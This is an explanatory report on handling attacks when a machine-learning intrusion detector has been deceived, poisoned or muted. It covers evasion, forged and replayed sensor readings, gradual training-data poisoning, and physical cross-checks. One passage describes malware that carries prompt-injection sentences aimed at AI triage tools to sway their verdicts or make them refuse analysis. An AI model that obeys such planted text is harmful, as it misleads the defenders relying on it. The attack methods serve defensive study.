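# Responding to an attack when a machine-learning intrusion detector has been compromised and reports that all is well

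## What an ML intrusion detector does, and what its silence is worth

An intrusion detector is software that monitors networks, computers or industrial equipment for signs of an attack and alerts the people responsible for those systems. Older products relied on rules that experts wrote by hand. A machine-learning (ML) intrusion detector uses a model trained on data to judge whether network traffic, computer activity or sensor readings show an attack. Organisations run ML detectors on office networks and on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps and boilers.

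Alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates them. When no alert comes, the team normally assumes that no attack is under way, and it is usually right. But it can't rely on that assumption if an attacker has deceived the detector, corrupted what it learned or switched it off, because the detector would then raise no alert during an attack. False assurance is the belief that no attack is under way, based on a detector that could not have reported one. An organisation in that position needs other reasons to suspect an attack and other ways to look for one. If the target is a plant, the organisation also has to decide when to bring in the people who run the equipment and keep it safe.

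### From raw data to an alert

Detectors differ in the data they take in. In *Machine Learning in Intrusion Detection*, Husák, Manoj and Kumar (2024) distinguish host-based detectors, which run on one computer and read its logs and system calls, from network-based detectors, which read traffic from a router or dedicated probe and cover many computers. An endpoint detector (EDR) is host-based. It uses a security agent on each computer to record activity and judges that activity with learned models and fixed rules. In OT the inputs may be physical measurements. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, gives examples at several levels of a plant. Some modern controllers run small models that look for local anomalies, other models analyse data from the supervisory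 system that operators watch, and threat detection on combined plant and office data runs at a higher level, in the business network.

On a network, a router usually copies passing traffic to the detector. Software condenses the packets into flows, each a summary of one exchange between two machines, partly because encryption hides the contents and inspecting every packet takes too much computing. It then computes numbers called features from each flow, such as its duration or byte count. The model turns these features into a score for how closely the flow resembles an attack, or how far it departs from normal. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alert.

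How much a detector's silence means depends a good deal on its threshold. A low threshold raises recall, the share of real attacks that the detector flags, but also produces more false alarms. Practitioners often accept lower recall to get fewer false alarms. According to Husák and colleagues, operators of threshold-based tools may reduce false alarms to zero regardless of the effect on recall, because an automatic response to a false alarm can cut off legitimate users or damage the infrastructure. A single network scan can spread over thousands of flows, so software has to group alerts before a person can use them.

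Models learn in two main ways. Developers train some on labelled records of known attacks and harmless activity, so that the model learns to separate the two. Such a model can recognise variants of the attacks in its training set but may fail on an attack that resembles none of them. Other models learn only normal behaviour and flag departures from it. For instance, a model that monitors a water tank might predict the next level from recent readings and use the gap between prediction and measurement as its score. These models can flag a kind of attack nobody has recorded before, but the alert means only that something is unusual, and an analyst has to find out what.

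Live traffic is unlabelled, so a model can learn from an organisation's current activity only by treating all of it as normal, including anything an intruder is doing at the time. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) listed this among the problems of anomaly detection, noting that an attacker might teach the system to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

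### Four places where an attacker can interfere

An attacker can subvert the detector through the sensor readings, the model's training data, the software that runs the model, or the layer that sorts or summarises alerts for the analyst.

A concealment attack alters the readings a detector receives so that an attacked process looks normal, for example by sending a false tank level while the real tank overflows. On a network, attackers more often use evasion, reshaping their own traffic by padding or delaying packets until its features fall on the harmless side of the detector's threshold. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) describe an evasion experiment that they consider realistic. The attacker knew only some of the features and changed only the contents of packets, and the detection rate fell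 from 99.9% to 70%.

Poisoning means shaping the data a detector learns from so that it later accepts an attack as normal. In another experiment that Apruzzese and colleagues review, poisoning cut detectors' accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%. The attacker could read the whole training set and add to it, which Apruzzese and colleagues think real intruders could hardly ever do.

Interfering with the running software requires no knowledge of machine learning. An intruder with sufficient rights on the computer can stop the program, block its data, change its settings or keep its alerts from leaving the machine. Apruzzese and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis, arguing that an attacker who controls the detector has already beaten the whole defence and has no need for subtle manipulation. That exclusion is sensible for research on models, but people responding to an attack cannot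 make it, because the intruder may control their detector.

The alert layer has become a target because language models now read some of the alerts. An attacker's text can reach such a model, which may treat it as an instruction. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for the security company Cisco Talos, describes 84 malware samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, that contain sentences addressed to AI analysis tools. The most effective techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar attempt in a backdoor linked to North Korea, and ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a code comment meant to make an AI scanner refuse to analyse the file. All three concern tools that examine suspicious files, a task related to ranking alerts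 but different from it, and they are better evidence that attackers try this than that it works on a defended network.

### Misses, drift and compromise

Detector integrity means that the detector's inputs, model, settings and output are still what its owner believes them to be. A detector can miss an attack without losing integrity. One with 90% recall misses one attack in ten while working as designed, and its owner can estimate that rate beforehand.

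Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs as conditions move away from the training data, for example when attackers change their methods or a plant alters its production process. The usual remedy is to retrain on recent data, though Husák and colleagues knew of no long-term measurements that an operator could use to decide how often. Retraining can also help a patient intruder, because the recent data may include the intruder's own activity.

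When a detector has been compromised, how it fails depends on the attacker. Drift, by contrast, tends to affect harmless activity too, and may show up as a rise in false alarms. A detector that an intruder has muted may have worked perfectly until the day of the attack, so its past test results don't show the share of attacks it detects now. Evasion is a borderline case, because the attacker disguises the traffic without tampering with the detector, which still records that traffic accurately. For a responder, evasion still belongs with compromise, because the attacker has chosen the conditions under which the detector fails.

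### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose that an operator reports a valve that moved without a command, and engineers put the chance of an attack at 20%. Their detector, when intact, catches 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. The SOC looks, and there is no alert. Bayes' rule gives the chance of an attack in the light of that silence:

P(attack | silence) = P(attack) × P(silence | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(silence | attack) + P(no attack) × P(silence | no attack)]

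If the detector is intact, the chance of silence is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 during an attack and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 otherwise. The chance of an attack with silence is then 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, and the chance of no attack with silence is 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.792. The chance of an attack given silence is therefore 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.792), or about 2.5%.

Now suppose there is an even chance that an attacker, if there is one, has muted the detector. The probability of silence during an attack is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55, because a muted detector is always silent and an unmuted one is silent with probability 0.10. If any attacker would certainly have muted the detector, this probability is 1; the rest of the calculation is the same in both cases.

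| State of the detector if an attack is under way | P(silence given attack) | Attack and silence | No attack and silence | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.10 | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 | 0.792 | 0.02 ÷ 0.812 = 2.5% |
| Even chance of muting | 0.55 | 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11 | 0.792 | 0.11 ÷ 0.902 = 12.2% |
| Certainly muted | 1.00 | 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.20 | 0.792 | 0.20 ÷ 0.992 = 20.2% |

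The last figure is slightly above 20% because an intact detector occasionally gives a false alarm on a quiet day, which makes silence very slightly more likely under attack. The SOC has learned practically nothing from checking the detector.

The 12% figure depends on several assumptions. The 20% must come from the operator's observation alone, before anyone consults the detector, or the calculation counts the detector's silence twice. The 90% and the 1% must apply to the whole period, such as one shift, rather than to each record. The calculation also assumes that only an attacker mutes the detector and that a muted detector never raises an alert. The even chance of muting is a judgement about this particular case, and there is no published rate to use instead. Whether 12% is enough to justify interrupting a plant depends on how much harm a needless interruption would do and how much a missed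 attack would do.

Improving the detector's recall helps little when an attacker may have muted it. If m is the chance that an attacker has muted the detector and r is its recall when intact, the chance of silence during an attack is m + (1 − m)(1 − r). For a detector known to be intact, raising recall from 90% to 99% cuts the probability of an attack given silence from 2.5% to 0.25%. With an even chance of muting, the same improvement cuts that probability only from 12.2% to 11.3%. To lower it much further, responders need evidence about the detector's state, or evidence about the attack that does not pass through the detector.

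Axelsson used the same theorem and found that a detector's silence was no cause for concern. He imagined a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so that only 2 records in 100,000 were related to an attack. At that rate, the absence of an alarm on a given record is almost always correct, whatever the detector's recall. He worried instead about the alarms, because a detector that caught every intrusion and gave one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records would still be wrong about a third of the times it fired. The two results are compatible because the reassurance in Axelsson's example comes from the rarity of attacks, and a detector that never fired would provide nearly as much of it. That reassurance no longer applies once an operator's report raises the chance of an attack to 20%.

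### How realistic are the attackers?

Researchers on network detectors have, in effect, been disputing the value of m for several years. Many papers show detectors failing under small, calculated changes to their inputs, but much of this work grants the attacker powers that real intruders seldom have. Apruzzese and colleagues list five such powers: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, the ability to submit inputs and observe the verdicts, and the ability to change either the real traffic or the numbers computed from it. An intruder with a foothold can alter their own traffic and guess some of the features. The other powers are hard to get, because the detector sits on a well-protected machine, its verdicts go to administrators, and the training data of a commercial product stay with the vendor. Apruzzese and colleagues say plainly that ML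 network detectors are not all unreliable, though the volume of research on such attacks might lead defenders to think so.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a related position paper, argues that actual attackers get past ML systems with simple tactics. Most published attacks instead use gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to each small change of input.

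*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023; current draft March 2026) makes the most thorough case for doubting that evasion attacks are practical. An attacker who edits packets has to produce the desired features while the packets still travel correctly and still do harm. Many features are hard to manipulate under these constraints. For example, the victim's machine determines the size and timing of its own replies, and an attacker cannot lengthen a session while shortening all the gaps within it. elShehaby and Matrawy also tested three detectors against a simulated attacker with full knowledge of them. The detectors performed much worse when that knowledge was current, but one daily retraining made it out of date and brought all three back above 90% accuracy. The retraining data contained none of the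 attack samples, so the result is not evidence that the detectors would withstand poisoning.

ElShehaby and Matrawy concede that three routes might work: padding traffic blindly, inferring the detector's behaviour from side signals such as response times, and practising on a substitute model. Each has a drawback. For example, blind padding can make an attack easier to detect, and the study behind the substitute-model route assumed access to half of the target's training data. Still, they think these methods "could potentially be lethal" to a detector.

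Work from 2026 is similarly cautious, with some dissent. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the model and calls that assumption highly unrealistic for deployed systems. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, present their evasion results as a weakness of the model, without claiming that every altered record corresponds to traffic someone could send. By contrast, *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) accepts that network traffic limits what an attacker can do but holds that practical evasion is still achievable, citing earlier work in which every tested model lost significant accuracy.

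Hardening a model against hostile inputs usually makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) calculate when this trade-off is worthwhile. If 1% of inputs are hostile and the ordinary model is 95% accurate, a hardened model is worth having only if its accuracy stays above about 94%, even before counting the extra cost of training. This calculation assumes that an error on a hostile input does no more damage than an error on an ordinary one. They acknowledge that the difference can be orders of magnitude, and it very likely is at a plant where an undetected attack could injure people.

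The sceptics have a good case when the attacker is an outsider trying to calculate a way past a network detector. In that case m is probably small, and even if it were one in ten, the detector's silence would still lower the engineers' 20% to 4.6%. The sceptics' case is much less reassuring when an intruder may have administrator rights, because stopping a program is a very simple tactic.

The sections below draw on experiments and real incidents. The experiments show how detectors fail under conditions that researchers chose. The incidents, including the 2017 Equifax breach and the 2017 attack on the Petro Rabigh petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia, show how people respond when they get no useful warning, but they are not documented cases of attackers deceiving or poisoning a learned model. It is hard to find a public incident in which both the detector's failure and the human response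 are documented in detail. Ransomware cases come closest, because the attackers disable endpoint detectors on their victims' machines.

A fuller case might yet appear in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies from the latest phase of work on the catalogue. The 2023 preprint of the paper by Raff and colleagues examines supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS, and discounts some because academics staged the attacks without malice, sometimes against systems in production. A staged attack can show that a model fails, but it involves no SOC that has to work out why its detector has gone quiet while an intruder is in the network.

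## Water-treatment experiments: sensor readings altered to look normal

Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known case of an attacker showing a plant's staff false normal readings. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) uses the attack code and footage of the plant to reconstruct how it worked. An early version took over the controllers that protected the centrifuges from excess gas pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor signals, then played them in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure. The control-room screens, and any alarm software that used the same signals, received values from before the attack.

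A later version, from 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors. Langner found that it suspended the controller's normal program, so the stored speed values stopped updating. This was cruder than replaying readings, which many accounts say this version did too. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so the frozen values would have looked right to anyone monitoring them. At one stage the code slowed the rotors from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120 and then sped them up again. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard this if they had taken off their protective headsets.

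It is uncertain how much damage Stuxnet did. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) report in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. This was more than they expected, even for an unreliable design, and they consider Stuxnet a possible cause. Langner cautions that nobody has published how many controllers were infected and that the plant's troubles could have had another cause. Still, the breakages and the noise were evidence that did not depend on the displays.

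Operators at Petro Rabigh also saw normal displays during the 2017 attack. But the evidence about deceiving machine-learning detectors comes from experiments, mostly on water systems.

### Four sensors out of 82

The founding experiment is by Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019; final version December 2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. In the plants they consider, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) read the sensors, operate the pumps and valves, and report the readings to a supervisory system. The detector works from those reports. The attacker has already disturbed the process and alters some of the reports to hide the disturbance.

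The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its developers train it only on normal operation, so it reproduces familiar combinations of readings accurately and unfamiliar ones badly. At each time step the detector computes the mean squared error between the readings and the model's version of them:

ε = [(r₁ − v₁)² + (r₂ − v₂)² + … + (rₙ − vₙ)²] ÷ n

Here n is the number of readings, r is a reading and v is the value that the model produces for it. The detector averages ε over a short window and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data, so only one training step in 200 had a larger error.

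A few readings can account for most of ε. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the model is off by 0.5 on four of 82 readings and by 0.02 on the other 78. Then ε is (4 × 0.25 + 78 × 0.0004) ÷ 82, or about 0.0126, and the four readings account for 97% of it. If the model were off by only 0.02 on those four too, ε would drop to 0.0004. Replacing the four with plausible-looking values doesn't guarantee this drop, because the model computes each value from all the readings, so a false reading that doesn't fit the neighbouring readings can raise the errors on them.

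Erba and colleagues used two datasets. BATADAL, named after the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms competition, comes from a simulated water network with 43 variables and includes a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. WADI comes from a real testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It has data from 82 usable sensors, covering 14 days of normal operation and two days when researchers carried out 15 attacks. Both systems distribute water rather than treat it, but their tanks, pumps and valves are much like those in a treatment plant.

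The experiment also varied which readings the simulated attackers could alter and what they knew. Some could alter every reading, while others could alter only a few, either those that proved most useful for concealment or all those connected to one PLC. One kind of attacker knew the model and its thresholds exactly. Another had recorded normal readings to learn from but knew only that the detector used deep learning. A third, included for comparison, replayed readings from an earlier day. The table gives the detector's recall, which here means the share of time steps under attack that it flagged.

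| Readings altered | No concealment | Old readings replayed | Readings forged with full knowledge of the detector | Readings forged without that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, 4 most useful | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| BATADAL, all on one PLC | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, 4 most useful | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
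| WADI, all on one PLC | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

In the best-known result, recall fell from 0.68 to 0.12 when the attacker altered 4 of WADI's 82 readings. That attacker had full knowledge of the detector and the best possible choice of sensors, advantages an intruder would rarely have. When the attacker lacked that knowledge but had equally well-chosen sensors, recall fell to 0.27. The one-PLC rows are probably closer to a real intrusion, and in those rows the attacker without inside knowledge still cut recall by nearly half on both systems.

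These figures count time steps, not attacks, so a detector with a recall of 0.12 could still alert the SOC to a long attack by flagging about one step in eight, though someone might dismiss such an intermittent alarm. But lower recall makes a step without a flag weaker evidence that there is no attack. If the engineers put the chance of an attack at 20%, as in the previous section, and the detector's false-alarm rate is 1%, one step without a flag lowers that chance to about 7.5% at a recall of 0.68, but only to about 18% at 0.12. A longer run of steps without a flag is stronger evidence, but the engineers can't treat the steps as independent, because a detector that misses one step is likely to miss the next.

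Erba and colleagues then ran the detector live on the WADI testbed, with 62 sensors reporting every ten seconds. In seven hours without attacks, it gave two false alarms, each lasting ten minutes. They repeated five of the earlier manipulations of the plant, and the detector caught four. When the attacker also altered the readings to hide the manipulations, it caught none, whether or not the attacker had inside knowledge of the detector. Software produced the false readings fast enough for a live attack, taking about five milliseconds on average for the attacker without inside knowledge. The researchers simulated the altering of the readings and let the attacker alter all of them, so the test was not a full intrusion.

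### Why replayed readings can raise the alarm

Replaying every reading reduced the detector's recall to zero on BATADAL, but replaying only some of them often made the attack easier to detect. With 25 of the 43 BATADAL readings replayed, the detector flagged 94% of the time steps under attack, compared with 60% when the attacker concealed nothing.

A replayed reading is a real reading recorded earlier. Yesterday's tank level matches yesterday's pump flows and pressures, so it looks strange if the detector receives it alongside today's flows. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, compare this to replaying old security-camera footage of a public place, where anyone who can check the weather and daylight by other means will notice the mismatch.

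Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings. That describes the simulated network fairly well when the attacker picks individual sensors, but their results include exceptions. On WADI, replaying 70 of the 82 readings lowered recall to 0.55, and replaying only the four most useful ones lowered it to 0.44. On BATADAL, replaying everything connected to one PLC lowered recall to 0.36, perhaps because readings from one station are consistent with each other. Responders therefore can't count on a partial replay setting off the detector.

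For a responder, the mismatch is more useful than the 95% figure. Any reading the attacker cannot alter should still follow the real process, so it should conflict with the false readings somewhere. Such a reading might come from the pressure at a neighbouring pumping station, a pump's electricity use, or a gauge on the tank itself. The first job is to work out which readings the attacker could have altered and which travel by another route.

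A person or program still has to compare the readings. Erba and Tippenhauer tested four other detectors and fooled three of them with very simple false readings. One of the three looked for rules connecting different sensors, so it should have noticed readings that conflicted. When the attacker falsified 4 of 43 readings, its recall fell from 0.47 to about 0.01. Replacing every reading with its long-run average fooled it even more thoroughly, because constant readings broke none of its rules. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild this detector from its published description and could not reproduce all of its original results.

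A person looking at a trend chart would probably have noticed that every line had gone flat, which is plainly wrong for a water system that fills and drains. A short loop like the one in Stuxnet may also be visible on a chart, since the noise in real signals does not repeat. Checking the raw trends takes a few minutes and needs no model, but it would not catch a careful forgery.

The fourth detector withstood every attack except replay. It compared three sensors with each other and with their values 100 time steps later. Replaying two of the three readings lowered its recall only from 1.00 to 0.77, while replaying all three lowered it to zero. When Erba and Tippenhauer removed either kind of comparison, simple false values evaded the detector. This was a small test on simulated data, but it suggests that checking both across sensors and over time works better than either check alone.

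### Later attacks and stronger detectors

Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore, from a learned detector by altering an average of 2.87 of the 12 readings it monitored, according to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026). In *Baiting AI* (2026), Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues used a liquid-mixing testbed built from commercial industrial equipment. Their attacker made small, well-timed disturbances to the process so that the effects resembled ordinary variation. The recall of five learned detectors fell by 17% to 28% against an attacker with no inside knowledge and by up to 99.95% against one with full knowledge. Pasikhani and colleagues did not test detectors that check physical rules.

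Defenders have tried adding hostile examples to the training data. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, trained models this way and reported 95% accuracy on recorded SWaT attacks. However, about 88% of the test records were normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 88%. They also made their hostile examples from the same attack recordings they used for testing. The result is little evidence of how well the new model would detect an attacker who adapts to it.

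A different approach is to look for changes in how readings vary together. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that such a detector flagged a stealthy manipulation of water levels at SWaT after 43.5 seconds, while two deep-learning detectors took 88 and 112.5 seconds. The comparison covers a single attack, which lasted more than eight minutes.

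The strongest recent results come from checking sensor readings against physical relations. *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) used a language model to write a detector made of such relations, such as the pressure a pump should add at a given flow, or the change in a tank's level given the water entering and leaving. The model tested each relation on normal data before including it, and was not used once the detector was running. On the BATADAL test attacks, the best version reached a recall of 0.874, compared with 0.349 for the strongest of six older methods. The older methods often detected the start of an attack but stopped detecting it once the concealment began.

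In one of those attacks, the attacker replayed old readings from one pumping station, but the station next to it drew from the same main and was still sending live pressures. The two stations' readings no longer agreed, and the detector kept its alarm on for 99% of the attack. In another attack, the intruder falsified a tank level on its way to the controller, while the level reported to the supervisory system stayed in its normal range. The same detector's alarm was on for only 19% of that attack, around one brief disturbance, and the older methods did no better than 23%. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the relations between readings and forged data to satisfy them.

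Albustami and Taha (2025), in *Breaking the Flow and the Bank*, simulated an attacker who falsified sensor readings in two standard water networks. The attacker needed to know only the targeted sensors and their hydraulic connections. The false readings obeyed the hydraulic equations and stayed within the detectors' statistical limits. The detectors did not flag them for long periods, while pumping costs rose and water flowed differently from what the operator intended. Passing a physical check therefore does not prove that readings are genuine if the attacker controls all the readings in the check.

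Ordinary test scores don't reveal where a detector has such gaps. In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) used a hydraulic test rig with 17 data channels. A detector caught 82.8% of random corruptions to one channel. They then looked at coordinated changes to up to four channels that could make a separate model misjudge a component's condition, for example by rating a failing cooler as healthy. In 64.7% of the cases they audited, a small change of the right kind could shift that judgement while barely moving the detector's score.

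In their second dataset, on crop yields, six of the 31 combinations of data sources had a harmful gap. Checking the fertiliser figures directly reduced this to two, and checking acreage as well removed the rest. Direct checks on one or two well-chosen quantities may therefore help more than improving the detector generally.

### Checking the process directly

The simplest physical check at a waterworks is the balance of a tank. Water that enters and does not leave must raise the level. In the standard form that Albustami and Taha use, the change in level is:

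change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ area of the tank

Suppose a tank has an area of 50 square metres and the flow meters show 200 cubic metres an hour entering and 160 leaving. The tank is gaining 40 cubic metres an hour, so the level must rise by 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8 metres an hour. If the level display stays flat, either the display is false, a flow meter is wrong, or water is escaping by a route the meters do not cover.

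Someone at the tank can narrow this down with a dipstick in 15 minutes, during which the level should rise by 20 centimetres. If it does, the display is wrong and the tank may overflow. If it doesn't, the display is correct, and either water is being lost or the flow meters are wrong. Neither result proves an attack, since level sensors can stick and pipes can burst, but both need attention whatever the detector reports.

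The calculation takes very little effort once the tank's dimensions are known. Its main limit is the accuracy of the meters. If each is accurate to within 2%, the inflow could be off by 4 cubic metres an hour and the outflow by 3.2. The worst combined error is 7.2 cubic metres an hour, or about 14 centimetres of level per hour, so the true rise is between 0.66 and 0.94 metres an hour. A flat display is far outside that range, but the effect of diverting 5 cubic metres an hour would stay within it and go undetected. The balance also does not measure what is in the water, so it would miss a change in chemical dosing.

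More seriously, the balance fails if the attacker has forged the flow readings to match the level. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) found the same limit on a surgical robot. An attacker who altered both channels compared in a consistency test could leave the result exactly unchanged, and needed only an approximate model of the robot to avoid detection. At least one number in the calculation should therefore come from outside the suspect network.

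Hand gauges and laboratory samples provide such numbers. A dipstick, a sight glass or a mechanical pressure gauge responds to the process itself, whereas a digital panel beside the tank may show values from the same PLC that the intruder has altered. Laboratory samples provide independent measurements of acidity and chlorine. These checks mostly require people's time, and can take a lot of it because pumping stations are often kilometres from the reservoir, as Erba and colleagues note. Each measurement covers one place at one moment, so it would miss a short attack between visits, and a laboratory result may arrive too late to prevent harm.

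Authenticated sensors attach a cryptographic proof of origin to each reading, so the receiver can reject any that were altered in transit. Erba and colleagues accept that fully authenticated signals would eventually prevent the attack at the process level. But many plants can't add authentication cheaply, because their decades-old devices support neither it nor encryption. Authentication also protects a reading only until software verifies it. An intruder on the machine that stores the readings or runs the detector could change them afterwards. A sensor that has been physically tampered with will also send false readings with valid proofs. Langner's account of Stuxnet describes a related problem in which the early version probably altered the calibration of the pressure sensors, which would have made true signals produce false pressures.

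The last check is to disturb the process slightly and see whether the sensor readings respond. This method is called physical watermarking. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli, who analysed replay attacks on control systems in 2009, later helped to develop it. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which the control system adds a small random signal to its commands. For example, a pump might run very slightly faster and slower in an unpredictable pattern. The real flow varies in response, so if an attacker replays last week's readings, today's pattern will be missing from them.

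The disturbance makes control slightly worse, so engineers have to balance its size against the chance of detecting a replay. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats this trade-off as an optimisation problem. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) describes a scheme that reduces the effect on control by adding the signal only periodically, and mentions timestamps on the data as an alternative. Watermarking is designed to catch replay. An attacker who shifts the live readings by a constant amount would preserve the echo, and one who knows both the command and the plant's response could imitate it. A plant would also have to prepare the method in advance, with the agreement of the people responsible for safety, because improvising a disturbance during a suspected attack could add to the danger.

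### Second detectors and models that watch for evasion

Buying a second detector and trusting the result when neither raises an alarm can fail, because the same forged readings can deceive both. Erba and colleagues sent the same forged readings to three kinds of model trained on BATADAL, without tailoring them to any of the three. With all 43 readings altered, recall fell from 0.60 to 0.14 for the autoencoder, from 0.63 to 0.12 for a recurrent network and from 0.67 to 0.18 for a convolutional network. The designs differ a good deal, but all three models had learned what normal operation looks like from the same data, and the forged readings resembled it.

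If two detectors receive the same readings, the absence of alarms from both is therefore much weaker evidence of normal operation than it seems. An independent check must share no data path, model or administrator account with the detector. A second model can qualify if it uses, for example, power measurements sent over a separate network to a machine with separate administrators. A better algorithm on the same feed is not independent because it shares the detector's data path.

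*Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, presents Iceman, software that detects attempts to evade network intrusion detectors made of many decision trees. Before the detector is deployed, a verification tool finds the regions of its input space where a small change to a record would change the detector's classification. Iceman then measures how close each new record is to those regions and flags the close ones as likely evasion attempts. This can warn an analyst, for example, that a record the detector classified as harmless may be a disguised attack. In four case studies, Iceman's detection performance was 98% or better, both with and without evasion attempts.

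Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that if a new model is trained to guard the first, it will need a guard of its own, and so on without end. Iceman avoids this by analysing the existing detector instead of training a second model. However, it assumes a limit on how far an attacker can change each feature, and a larger change could fall outside the regions it has mapped. It also uses the same traffic records as the detector, so if an intruder falsifies those records before they arrive, both will be working from false data. Nor does it protect against someone with the rights to shut down the machine on which both programs run.

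## Poisoned training data: a detector taught to accept the attack

The forged readings in the water experiments fool a detector only while the attacker keeps sending them. Poisoning changes the model, and the change remains after the attacker stops interfering with the data.

Owners retrain detectors to correct for drift in the monitored process, for instance after a waterworks replaces a pump. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites an earlier study of two datasets collected from the same testbed at different times. The process had drifted so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data until the researchers retrained it.

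When a detector collects its own training data, an intruder can add to it just by sending traffic or falsifying sensor readings. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that real intruders can often write to a training set, but there is less reason for that doubt with detectors like these.

The usual safeguard is to leave any data that raised an alert out of retraining. This keeps out abrupt changes, but a small change still gets through. After retraining, the detector treats that change as normal, so the next one can go slightly further. BAE Systems' *THUTMOSE* (2016), a study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, calls this process adversarial drift.

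### The boiling frog

The best-known early work is by researchers at Berkeley and Intel, whose papers include *ANTIDOTE* (2009). They studied a detector for denial-of-service attacks, floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a target, on a backbone network. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested the detector on traffic volumes from 54 links of Abilene, a US research network, at five-minute intervals.

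The detector uses the subspace method. Traffic on the links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds them by looking for the directions in which the data vary most. The detector keeps four of these patterns as its model of normal traffic and raises an alarm when a new measurement is too far from any combination of them:

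alarm if |y − ŷ|² > threshold

Here y is the list of 54 volumes, each measured from its average, and ŷ is the nearest combination of the four patterns.

The simulated attacker controlled one entry point to the network and added irregular extra traffic along the route of the planned flood. This raised the variance on that route, so the patterns PCA learned as normal shifted towards it. Suppose θ is the angle between the route and the space of normal patterns. A flood of size d leaves a gap of d × sin θ between y and ŷ. If θ falls from 90° to 30°, the gap halves and its square falls to a quarter, so a flood that would have raised the alarm may stay below the threshold.

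On clean data, the detector missed about 4% of the floods. When the attacker raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% for one week, the miss rate rose to 24%. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) gives the group's later figures for the same increase in traffic. The miss rate rose from 3.67% to 28%, though that attacker could see only the traffic at their own entry point.

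The group also tested a slower schedule, called "boiling frog". The detector's owner retrained it each week on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it had flagged. The attacker began with a little extra traffic and added more each week. Rubinstein and colleagues report a 50% chance of evasion after three weeks of 5% weekly growth. Slower growth was harder to detect but took many more weeks.

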